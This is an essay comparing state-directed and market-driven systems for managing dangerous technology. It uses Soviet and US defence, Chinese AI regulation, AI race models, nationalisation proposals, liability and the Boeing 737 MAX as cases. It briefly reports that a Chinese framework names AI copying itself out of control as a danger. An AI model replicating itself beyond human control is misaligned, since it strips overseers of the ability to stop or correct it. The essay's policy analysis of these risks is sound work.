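# State-directed and market-driven innovation systems and the management of safety-critical technology

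## State-directed and market-driven systems, and what is being compared

In a state-directed system, the government sets the goals, allocates the resources and can order producers to start or stop, whether or not it owns them. In a market-driven system, competing private firms choose what to build and take the profit or loss, and the government is their customer, their regulator or both. The usual examples are the Soviet weapons industry for state direction and the United States for the market-driven system.

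Writers on innovation have mostly asked whether state-directed or market-driven systems invent faster. Safety-critical technology, such as missiles, reactors, airliners and coal mines, can kill people or cause large-scale damage when it fails. It also raises the question of whether the two kinds of system differ in how reliably the machines work, whether news of accidents gets out, and whether anyone can stop a programme once it is running.

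Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has made the question pressing. Private firms build it in both leading countries, including Anthropic and OpenAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, but their governments have very different powers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both worldwide and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, 2026). The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions later that month (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). Chinese officials have intervened more in a firm's daily operations. Provincial authorities in Zhejiang reportedly screen investors before they may meet DeepSeek's leaders, and some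 of the firm's staff have reportedly surrendered their passports (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025). AI is too new to have much of a record of accidents or cancelled programmes, but defence, nuclear power, aviation and mining have decades of one.

### Four questions inside each label

The labels "state-directed" and "market-driven" each combine answers to four questions: who owns the producer, who sets its goals, who inspects it, and how freely news travels. Real systems mix these answers, unlike the caricature of state direction, in which the state owns the factory, writes its plan, inspects its own work and censors the newspapers.

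By November 2026 the US government held equity in 40 companies, according to Klaassen (2026) in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, and its 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel made it the largest single shareholder. A stake does not always bring control. In October 2026 the president announced that taxpayers would receive 40 percent of a new submarine yard run by the defence start-up Anduril, but Herbst (2026), in *The Charter*, found no terms for the deal and so could not tell whether the public would have any say in what the yard does. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is private, but the investors in its latest funding round include the state telecoms groups China Mobile and China Telecom as well as the internet firm Tencent, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

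A government can steer a private firm's goals without owning shares in it, through contracts or threats. For example, The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that Michael, a senior Pentagon official, vowed to use export controls and other executive powers against AI labs that do not cooperate.

The effect of inspection depends heavily on whom the inspectors answer to and what they look for. Independent oversight means inspection and enforcement by a body that does not answer to whoever wants the programme to succeed. A country can have a great deal of inspection but very little independent oversight. It can also inspect rigorously for something other than safety. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has sent teams to audit AI models, and Singer and Sheehan report that the auditors concentrated on how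 the models answer politically sensitive questions. In September 2026 the regulator was reportedly investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot over data that may have reached Anthropic (Stan 2026, *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*).

The flow of news also varies independently of ownership. A private contractor on a classified American programme may disclose as little as a state factory, while a state-owned railway in a country with a free press will struggle to hide a crash.

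Separating ownership, goals, inspection and press freedom matters for drawing lessons from these systems. Suppose a Soviet missile explodes and nobody outside hears of it for thirty years. State ownership might be to blame, or pressure to meet the plan's targets, or inspectors who feared their superiors, or censorship. Nationalising AI labs would change their ownership and perhaps their goals, but might leave inspection and press freedom unchanged.

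### Three national arrangements

Under Stalin the Soviet state owned the weapons factories and ran them through industrial ministries. Harrison and Markevich reconstruct this system from Russian archives in *Hierarchies and Markets*. In December 1936 the new ministry for the defence industry had 274 establishments, including aircraft plants, shipyards, firing ranges and design bureaus. The design bureaus developed new weapons before the factories made them. By the early 1930s the security police had more than four hundred imprisoned specialists working in prison design bureaus, nearly half of them on military projects. After the war the government created new bodies for atomic weapons, missiles and radar. The nuclear ministry was called "medium engineering", a name that did not reveal its work.

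The Soviet plan had the force of law, but the army still had to bargain for its weapons. Each year Stalin gave it a budget in rubles, and its officers negotiated price, quantity and quality with the factories. Harrison and Markevich call this a quasi-market, a market that a ruler sets up among his own subordinates. The army was almost the only buyer, but the factories had the stronger bargaining position because most were effectively the only makers of their product and the army could not do without weapons.

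A Soviet arms factory could gain by inflating its reported costs. If the army has V rubles and expects to pay a price P* for each gun, it expects Q* = V/P* guns. If the factory obtains a higher price P', it still receives all V rubles but delivers only Q' = V/P' guns. With 100 million rubles and a planned price of 50,000, the army expects 2,000 guns; at 62,500 it gets 1,600. A factory could also gain by keeping the price and making a worse gun, which is why the army kept its own officers in the plants full time to watch production. Stalin tolerated the haggling partly because he could not settle every detail himself, and probably also because an army that owned its own arms industry might have become strong enough to challenge him.

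Planners, arbitrators, auditors and the security police also monitored the factories from outside and reported to the government or the Politburo, the party's ruling committee. All of them ultimately answered to the leader who wanted the weapons, so by the definition above the Soviet defence industry had many layers of inspection but no independent oversight.

American defence is a poor example of a free market. *System-on-System Competition in Defense Innovation* (Dew and Lewis, 2022) describes a sector in which six large contractors, including Lockheed Martin and Boeing, dominate the production of major weapons, and the Department of Defense acts as "kingpin" through its contracts and rules. Congress also has its own preferences about what to buy. One dominant buyer therefore bargains with a handful of sellers, as Harrison and Markevich found in Moscow. Because the sector has relatively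 little competition, an overpriced American fighter is weak evidence about how competition performs.

Large differences remain. The American contractor's shareholders can lose their own money. Ludwig von Mises, the Austrian economist whom Harrison and Markevich quote, thought this decisive because managers with no property at stake would be reckless with everyone else's. American courts enforce the contract, whereas in the Soviet case the ruler decided whether to step in and for whom. *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (Porcaro, 2026) explains that the American state can seize almost any kind of private property, including a company's stock, but the Constitution obliges it to pay "just compensation". In the Soviet Union, Stalin's orders could override the law or were themselves law.

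The American economy is more market-driven in industries where the Pentagon is a small customer. Dew and Lewis put semiconductor revenue in 2020 at $433 billion, against about $300 billion for the six big defence contractors combined. In 2019 those contractors invested $6 billion in research and development, while the six largest information technology firms invested $70 billion. Frontier AI developed in the commercial sector, and its makers did not need military customers to get started. They have since drawn closer to the government. In July 2026 the administration was deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to press reports summarised in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Officials call the arrangement voluntary, but the reporters' sources dispute that. In October a White House task force on "super intelligence"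 told the companies to report incidents promptly. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

In China, state-owned groups build the weapons, such as the Aviation Industry Corporation of China for aircraft and Norinco for tanks and artillery. Private firms build most of the leading AI models, overseen by party and state regulators. Dew and Lewis stress how far this is from Soviet planning, because the Chinese government fuses civilian and military technology and cultivates commercial industries, whereas the Soviet government ran a separate military economy by command. The Chinese government supports industry partly through venture capital. Singer and Sheehan report that Chinese authorities set up an average of 238 new government funds a year between 2013 and 2018,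 and then used this system to fund AI.

The regulators have other means of control. During a crackdown that began in 2020, they fined the e-commerce group Alibaba $2.8 billion and halted the stock market listing of its affiliate Ant Group at the last minute, and state entities took board seats at some technology firms. Developers of public AI services file them with the Cyberspace Administration, which approved 64 generative AI services in 2023 and 238 in 2024. Developers may soon need permission to sell abroad too. In October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies, including large models, to the list of those whose export they ban or restrict, and a social media account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had already completed the registration, as ChinaTechNews.com staff reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take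 AI models abroad, state media says* (2026).

Chinese AI firms are neither fully independent of the state nor fully controlled by it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes China's free release of AI models as a deliberate national strategy backed by state policy and capital. The committee is an interested party, since its report recommends that Congress build an American alternative. Singer and Sheehan describe a messier process. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration drafted rules requiring all training data and outputs to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. Scholars objected in public, companies such as Baidu lobbied in private, and the final version three months later was much softer. Singer and Sheehan see this as part of a cycle in which Chinese leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel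 behind.

### What would count as doing better

Reliability is how often a system does its specified job without failing, and engineers can measure it as failures per launch, per flight hour or per year of reactor operation. Accident reporting means telling other operators, regulators, the public or foreign governments about failures and near misses. Researchers can measure it by listing all accidents now known from any source, then counting how many the operator disclosed at the time and recording how long disclosure took.

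The ability to halt is the power and willingness to cancel, suspend or renounce a programme already under way. One measure is the share of programmes past a given stage that were halted, though the choice of stage matters if, as the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued, American weapons programmes tend to start from below and Soviet ones from above. Halting differs from restraint, which means holding back from building or deploying something because of its dangers, and accepting some disadvantage by doing so. A defence minister who cancels a missile programme because it is over budget shows the ability to halt but not restraint.

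Verification is how outsiders check that a promised restraint is holding. Its quality is the chance that they catch a concealed breach in time for a response.

### The traps of comparison

Apart from their economic systems, the most obvious difference between the Soviet Union and the United States was wealth. Harrison and Markevich use estimates that put Soviet output per head in the late 1920s at about one fifth of the American level and one quarter of the British. Soviet industry also expanded rapidly, from about 4,000 aircraft a year in the decade before the Second World War to nearly 30,000 a year during it. If Soviet machines failed more often than American ones, poverty and rapid expansion could be to blame as well as state direction. A fairer test would compare the Soviet Union with an equally poor capitalist country, or state and private operators within one country.

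There are also few cases to compare. The Soviet Union was both a one-party dictatorship and a state-directed economy, so researchers cannot separate the effects of planning from those of terror and censorship by studying its history alone. Countries also change over time. Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods, and a finding about one may not hold for the next.

Harrison and Markevich could cite defence committee papers and ministry files because historians gained access to them after the Soviet collapse. Much of the later Soviet military record is still closed, as is most of China's. Open files are not necessarily accurate either. Soviet planners got their information largely from producers, who had strong reasons to slant it, so a factory's report to its minister contains what its managers wanted the minister to believe. Officials at all levels also tried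 to look obedient while doing something else.

Secrecy distorts the comparison most because it biases the accident count in a predictable direction. If two countries each have ten serious accidents, and one discloses nine while the other discloses three, the more open country looks three times as dangerous on the published record. Secrecy can also hide successes. A government that quietly drops a dangerous project gets no credit for restraint, and outsiders cannot count the faults that engineers at a closed plant catch in time. This applies to classified American programmes as much as to Soviet ones.

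## The case for state direction

The case for state direction begins with competition. A firm building something dangerous can take its time if it has no close rivals, but otherwise every month it spends on safety gives a rival a chance to overtake it. Supporters of state direction think a government in command can remove that pressure. It has no investors to satisfy, and it can order every developer to stop, keep dangerous knowledge secret, and merge competing projects into one.

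AI companies have themselves said that competition can undermine safety. In its charter, OpenAI warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. A government can bind all the firms on its territory, which the firms cannot easily do themselves.

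### How rivals trade safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this worry mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

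Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger µ is, the more differences in capability settle the race and the less a team gains by cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows how capable it or anyone else is. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so the cut gains it εse/µ. But the team would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Gain and cost balance when

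s = µ/(en)

and the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team chooses complete safety. A lone developer has nobody to beat, so it gains nothing by skimping and also chooses complete safety. With µ = 1 the results are:

| Developers | Safety level at e = 1 | Disaster risk at e = 1 | Disaster risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
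| 3 | 0.33 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 80% | 60% |

Safety falls as more teams join because each team expects to win less often, and so to suffer from its own recklessness less often, while a given cut in safety still improves its odds by the same amount. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful way to reduce the number of teams is to encourage mergers. In this model, a government that merged five firms into one would cut the risk from 80 percent to zero.

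The zero depends on the strong assumption that rivals are the only reason to skimp on safety. An official with a deadline has a reason to hurry even without a competitor. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm earns more as its technology advances, so even a monopolist keeps going until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra risk of disaster. Two competing firms always go at least as far as the monopolist. Merging firms should therefore make them stop sooner, but it does not make the technology safe.

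More rivals can lower the danger instead of raising it when each team knows its own capability but not the others' and capability matters a great deal. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the formula for this case gives a disaster risk of 3 percent for two teams and 1.3 percent for five. The risk falls because only teams that know they are weak take risks, and a weak team seldom beats four others.

People seem to react to rivals roughly as the model assumes. In an experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), paired players chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe choices brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs but added to the player's own risk, which was capped at 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Players' early habits, their opponents' behaviour, fear of falling behind and appetite for risk all drove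 unsafe choices. An important difference from the AI case is that reckless players endangered only themselves.

### A speed limit for every firm

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much a binding rule might achieve. He models three labs during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the labs race, the period lasts 18 months and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. A common limit on the share of computing power that each lab may spend on making its models more capable would extend the period to 69 months and cut the probability of catastrophe to 4.1 percent. Requiring every lab to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without a speed limit, would cut that probability to only 53.6 percent.

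The 18 months and the 75 percent are model inputs that Gan took from a scenario by a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, so the exact gains are only illustrative. His reasoning about incentives depends less on those numbers. Each lab gets the whole benefit of arriving early but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. If one lab slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to safety controls and audits in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it does not slow the race.

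Gan's result supports compulsion more than state ownership, because a regulator could impose the same limit on private firms. Labs would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. But Gan acknowledges that labs publish late and keep some research private, and that anything they publish for each other also reaches foreign rivals.

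### Aschenbrenner's government project

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a single national project in *IV. The Project*, from his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would be running some form of AI project by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it should. He imagined the leading labs merging more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government. He expected AI researchers to remain civilians, and the government to deal with the venture much as the Pentagon deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

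One of his reasons is safety. The labs are "startups, with all the usual commercial incentives", and competition could push all of them to rush through the most dangerous stage. He imagines researchers who find ambiguous warning signs and must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. A company that delays may fall behind a competitor across town. A merged project could use some of its lead over China to solve the problem. He doubts ordinary regulation could move fast enough to help.

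In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2, and a lead of 0.6 gives 0.6. If pooling chips and researchers gave the United States a longer lead over China, it could be more cautious.

Aschenbrenner also argues that the government should command superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, because it would be a weapon. He does not want "random CEOs (or random nonprofit boards) with the nuclear button". He points out that private companies help make parts for American nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one. Courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders have long checked the government's use of force, but the special governance arrangements of AI labs, he writes,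 collapsed at their first test.

His remaining argument is that a company probably cannot keep a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, secret from a determined Chinese intelligence service. A government could vet and monitor researchers, have them work in secure rooms and guard the data centres. If China stole the weights, American caution would do little good, because everyone would depend on Chinese precautions. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab already. But secrecy protects only what rivals cannot work out for themselves. *An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, asks which hard step the government could stop China from reproducing, and notes that a few engineers at a start-up built effective software around existing models in a few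 months.

Aschenbrenner admits that the government may do the job badly. He recalls that in the early years of atomic research the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for officials to give him only $6,000, and that an American committee ignored a British report on the bomb for months. He is "not confident that a government project would be competent", but thinks the alternative is worse. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) agrees that a careless central project could damage national security more than the present arrangement does. It also describes how the government could end the domestic race without buying or seizing any company. The government would control all the computing power needed to train frontier models, so nobody else could train one.

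### Calls to nationalise, and the argument from China

Aschenbrenner's case is based on national security, but some calls for state control come from critics of corporate power. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) recall that the founders of both companies feared what firms like Google would do with AI and promised to serve humanity instead. Schneier and Sanders think market incentives then turned both companies into businesses that protect investor value.

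In October 2026 the journalist Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). He attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that, by his account, would let regulators step in only when a model threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. He also argued that because the public cannot see into the labs, it cannot tell whether their warnings of extinction are sincere or meant to attract investors. When readers took his column for a bailout plan, he replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that the companies' owners should get nothing and that the matter was "a sovereignty question".

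Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad powers over private industry for national defence. In an earlier essay, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, he conceded that the act may not allow outright nationalisation. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and a year later Congress let the act's power to requisition property lapse. The Constitution would also require the government to pay just compensation for the companies.

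Some executives take the prospect of nationalization seriously. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned other technology leaders that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI mused that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work.

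Other writers argue that China already has the power that American advocates want. *Is CCP authoritarianism good for building safe AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, contrasts an American habit of allowing things until someone bans them with a Chinese one of "we might shut your company down or put you in jail". The post adds that the party is more likely to pursue AI safely because it has no concern for profits. Beijing has used such power to halt Ant Group's listing and to freeze approvals of new nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Chinese officials also appear to take the danger seriously. *Emergency response measures for catastrophic AI risk* reports that a national framework names as dangers AI that helps with weapons of mass destruction and AI that copies itself out of control.

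The claim about profits is weaker, because China's leading AI labs are mostly private firms with investors. The post itself warns against trusting the party, which restricts speech to stay in power. A government that can stop a project overnight must also learn that something is wrong. Another thread, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, adds that censorship would make the world less likely to hear of early accidents, and that far fewer people in China work on the risks of superintelligence.

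### When the state is the one racing

A national project ends the race among a country's own labs but not the race with other countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. Merging each country's labs would reduce the number of teams but could make the remaining ones more hostile. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) warns that other states may fear that a national project will be used against them, and proposes an American-led project with allies instead.

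The race formula shows how much this could matter, because the risk depends on the number of teams (n) multiplied by their enmity (e). Four firms with an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1 face a 50 percent risk of disaster. If two governments merge the firms into two national projects and enmity rises to 1, the risk is still 50 percent. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. Wartime governments might hold such a view.

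Defenders of state direction can reply that two governments can negotiate more easily than a dozen companies and can enforce at home whatever they agree. Fudenberg and Koh, who suggest that their model may also apply to countries, find that success depends on trust and on how quickly each side notices that the other has stopped. Both sides race until disaster strikes if trust is low, but two rational rivals almost never race forever if it is high. Secrecy, one of the advantages claimed for a state project, makes it harder to see that a rival has stopped.

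Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply differently in *Against racing to AGI*, arguing that racing is against a country's own interest because it raises the risk of catastrophe and makes its opponent more likely to race. Supporters of racing, by contrast, treat it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right, a government that understood the danger would hold back without a treaty. It is doubtful that governments see it that way. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

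The authority that can stop a project may also be the one that most wants it to go ahead. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened in February 2026 to use the Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The government was trying to remove a limit that a private company was defending, using the same law that Ackerman hopes to use against the companies.

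The best reply is that a government has more to lose than a firm. In Gan's model, a lab counts only its own share of the danger, while a government responsible for a whole population should count much more of it. This argument holds only if the people who would suffer can influence the decision. Aschenbrenner relies on Congress and the courts to provide that influence, and suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's leaders. He notes that Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project. A project secret enough to keep out Chinese spies would leave few outsiders able to warn senators that something had gone wrong.

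## The case for private developers in a competitive market

Unlike a secret government project, a private firm in an open society faces victims who can sue, customers who can leave, investors who can withdraw their money, rivals and reporters who look for faults, and staff who can resign and speak out. Defenders of private development think a company therefore suffers more, and sooner, for carelessness than a ministry does, even if its directors are no more careful than officials.

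Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, gave a broad defence of private AI development in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was responding partly to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the public to own half of each of the largest AI companies. According to the libertarian Cato Institute (2026), the companies would pay a one-off 50 percent tax in shares, and the government would use its votes and board seats to block decisions it thought harmful. Thierer rejects both outright government ownership and "soft" ownership, in which the government takes a stake or a share of the profits.

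Thierer's main argument for private developers is that markets discover things officials cannot know in advance, such as which firms and designs will work. If the government owned AI companies, officials would choose the winners and firms would compete for their favour. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who thought that a commission responsible for an industry's performance comes to equate the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Carter appointed Kahn to the board that set American airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that only abolishing the board would help consumers. Thierer also fears that a government with shares in an AI company would influence what its models tell people.

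Most of this concerns innovation and free speech. Thierer writes little about accidents, though he accepts "generally applicable regulations". His usual rule, as the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises it, is that experiments should go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and that targeted laws should deal with specific abuses. This leaves much of accident prevention to courts, customers and investors.

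### Liability and insurance

If courts make a company pay for all the harm it causes, it gains by spending on safety until another dollar prevents only a dollar of expected harm. Officials don't have to work out the best precautions, because the company has the knowledge and the motive to do it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil thinks this approach suits frontier AI. Developers create risks they do not bear, such as a model helping terrorists build a bioweapon, and liability would pass the cost back to them.

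American courts have begun to hear lawsuits over general-purpose AI models, some alleging that chatbots drove users to suicide. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), wants courts to rely mainly on negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. When a model does something that would be a crime if a person did it, he would let the victim go before a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

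However, a company cannot pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 who would treat a $100,000 judgment as a $30,000 one. A firm that could cause a catastrophe would likewise disregard any damages beyond its assets.

Suppose an AI firm has $1 billion in assets, and its product has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. A safety programme costing $50 million would cut that chance to 0.1 percent. It would prevent 0.9 percent × $100 billion = $900 million of expected damage, 18 times its cost. But the firm can lose only its $1 billion, so the programme saves it just 0.9 percent × $1 billion = $9 million. If it cares only about its own money, it will not spend the $50 million. A richer firm has more to lose:

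| Firm's assets | Expected saving to the firm | Does it buy the $50 million programme? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $9 million | No |
| $5 billion | $45 million | No |
| $10 billion | $90 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | $900 million | Yes |

The programme becomes worth its cost once a firm has about $5.6 billion to lose. Shavell shows that negligence works somewhat better than a rule that makes the firm pay for every accident, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If courts counted the programme as proper care, the threshold would fall to $5 billion, given a 1 percent chance that a firm skipping it would lose everything. The cap on losses also encourages firms to enter businesses they should avoid. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage.

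Insurance could close the gap, but the firm has little reason to buy it. Even with the safety programme in place, a fair premium for $100 billion of cover would be 0.1 percent, or $100 million, and 99 percent of that would pay for losses the firm would never have to bear. If a law compelled the firm to insure, spending $50 million on the safety programme would cut its fair premium from $1 billion, everything it owns, to $100 million, and the insurer would in effect act as its safety inspector.

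Compulsory liability insurance works only if the insurer can see how careful the firm is. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that it weakens the incentive to take care when insurers cannot observe that care, and that it may also shut out small firms that do valuable work. An earlier paper of his notes that an insurer can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but may struggle to judge how well it trains its operators. Judging how thoroughly an AI lab has tested a model is probably closer to the second task. An insurer would also need to be able to pay out $100 billion.

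LawAI, a legal research institute that supports liability, acknowledges that liability has trouble with harms so large that no court could enforce the damages. One answer is to penalise firms for near misses. Suppose a near miss is ten times as likely as the disaster, and the safety programme cuts both risks by nine-tenths, reducing the chance of a near miss from 10 percent to 1 percent. If a court took the firm's whole $1 billion for a near miss, the programme would save the firm an expected $90 million or so from near misses alone, and the firm would buy it.

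Relying on liability would require courts to bankrupt companies over accidents that did little damage, and courts would first have to learn of those accidents. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits discourages AI developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, though society depends on them to find those risks. He considers liability on its own "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and wants government bodies or neutral experts to check developers' precautions in advance.

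### Customers who leave

A company can lose its customers long before a court rules against it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Within weeks of the second crash, Garuda, Indonesia's national airline, asked to cancel its order for 50 of the planes, of which it had received one, because its passengers no longer trusted them (Fortune, 2019). The planes were grounded for 21 months. *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (Sterman and Quinn, 2023) reports that Boeing had lost 1,043 orders for them by the end of October 2020. An airline that could buy only from its own government's factories could not punish the manufacturer of a bad aircraft in this way.

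Still, 3,320 orders remained. In January 2024 a panel tore off another 737 MAX in flight, and Boeing lost more than $9 billion of its market value in a morning. Fortune (2024) reported that Bank of America analysts nevertheless expected the company to get through the crisis because large airliners have only two main makers. Frontier AI also has few suppliers. The Washington Examiner's *Trusting the market on AI isn't conservative. It's dangerous* notes from the political right that a handful of companies control the best models, the largest datasets and the computing power.

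*Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2015) measures how much firms lost from damage to their reputations when British financial regulators punished them. At the time, the regulators announced an investigation only after it was over and they had set the fine. Share prices therefore reacted to all the news at once, and the researchers could separate the fine from the rest of the fall. On average, the reputational loss was nearly nine times the fine, but it appeared only when the firm had wronged its customers or investors. When the misconduct hurt other people, as money laundering does, the share price did not react.

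Research on pollution has reached a similar conclusion. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated an older American study with newer data and again found that share prices fell after a violation, but that damage to reputation did not account for a significant part of the fall. These studies cover ordinary misconduct, and a disaster might provoke a stronger reaction. Even so, the lack of a significant reputational penalty is a serious weakness in the case for private AI, because the victims of a cyberattack or a bioweapon made with a chatbot's help may never have used the chatbot, whereas airline passengers are indirect customers of the company that built the plane.

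### Investors who stop paying

Another argument for private firms is that they abandon failing projects sooner. The economist Mariana Mazzucato wants governments to organise innovation around missions such as the Apollo moon landings. Boudreaux, in *Mission Impossible*, replies that a private firm can tell from its profits and losses when a project is not worth finishing, whereas officials spend other people's money and have reason to seek larger budgets. His main example contrasts Boeing's abandoned supersonic airliner with the Anglo-French Concorde, though Boeing's project depended on federal money that Congress withdrew. Boudreaux acknowledges that his paper presents no empirical evidence on whether missions work.

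Economists have a more precise account of why a state might keep funding a bad project. Suppose a project needs $100 million now and $100 million in two years, and will then earn $150 million. It loses $50 million overall, but funders often cannot tell this at the outset. Once they have spent the first $100 million, spending the second brings in $150 million, so a single funder who learns the truth at that point does better by continuing. Engineers who expect the second payment have little reason to hold back a weak proposal. Qian and Xu (1992), in *Innovation and Financial Constraints Centralised and Decentralised Economies*, describe the funder's position as moving from "too early to know" to "too late to stop". Centralised economies respond by screening proposals harder at the start, which also eliminates some of the good ones.

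Several independent funders can escape the trap of rescuing failing projects. Because they do not share all their information, they find it hard to agree on a rescue, which makes their threat to stop funding believable. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and R&D Ownership Structures of the Firm*, argue that a socialist state cannot copy this arrangement because all its enterprises are in effect divisions of one firm. They cite a list of 87 revolutionary innovations made during the Soviet Union's lifetime, 86 of which came from capitalist economies. They also find that drug companies with more outside research alliances produce more new kinds of medicine. This evidence is about invention and does not show that investors stop dangerous projects.

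By the same theory, large corporations share the state's weakness when they fund research internally. An AI lab such as Google DeepMind, which has a rich parent company, should therefore be harder to stop than a start-up with several backers. A bigger problem is that investors will abandon a safe model that nobody buys, but have no financial reason to abandon a dangerous one that sells well unless they expect the danger to cost them money.

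### People who can expose a fault

Companies gain when customers learn that a rival's product is unsafe, and their own products give buyers something to compare it with. Journalists gain from reporting the story. After the second Boeing MAX crash, more than 40 countries grounded the plane or closed their airspace to it, while the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), waited several days, according to WHDH's *Boeing takes hit to its reputation after 2 plane crashes*. Boeing did not ground the planes itself. Sterman and Quinn describe pressure from airlines, pilots, foreign governments and victims' families before the president grounded them. Neither Boeing nor the FAA could keep the matter quiet, but the pressure came too late to prevent the second crash.

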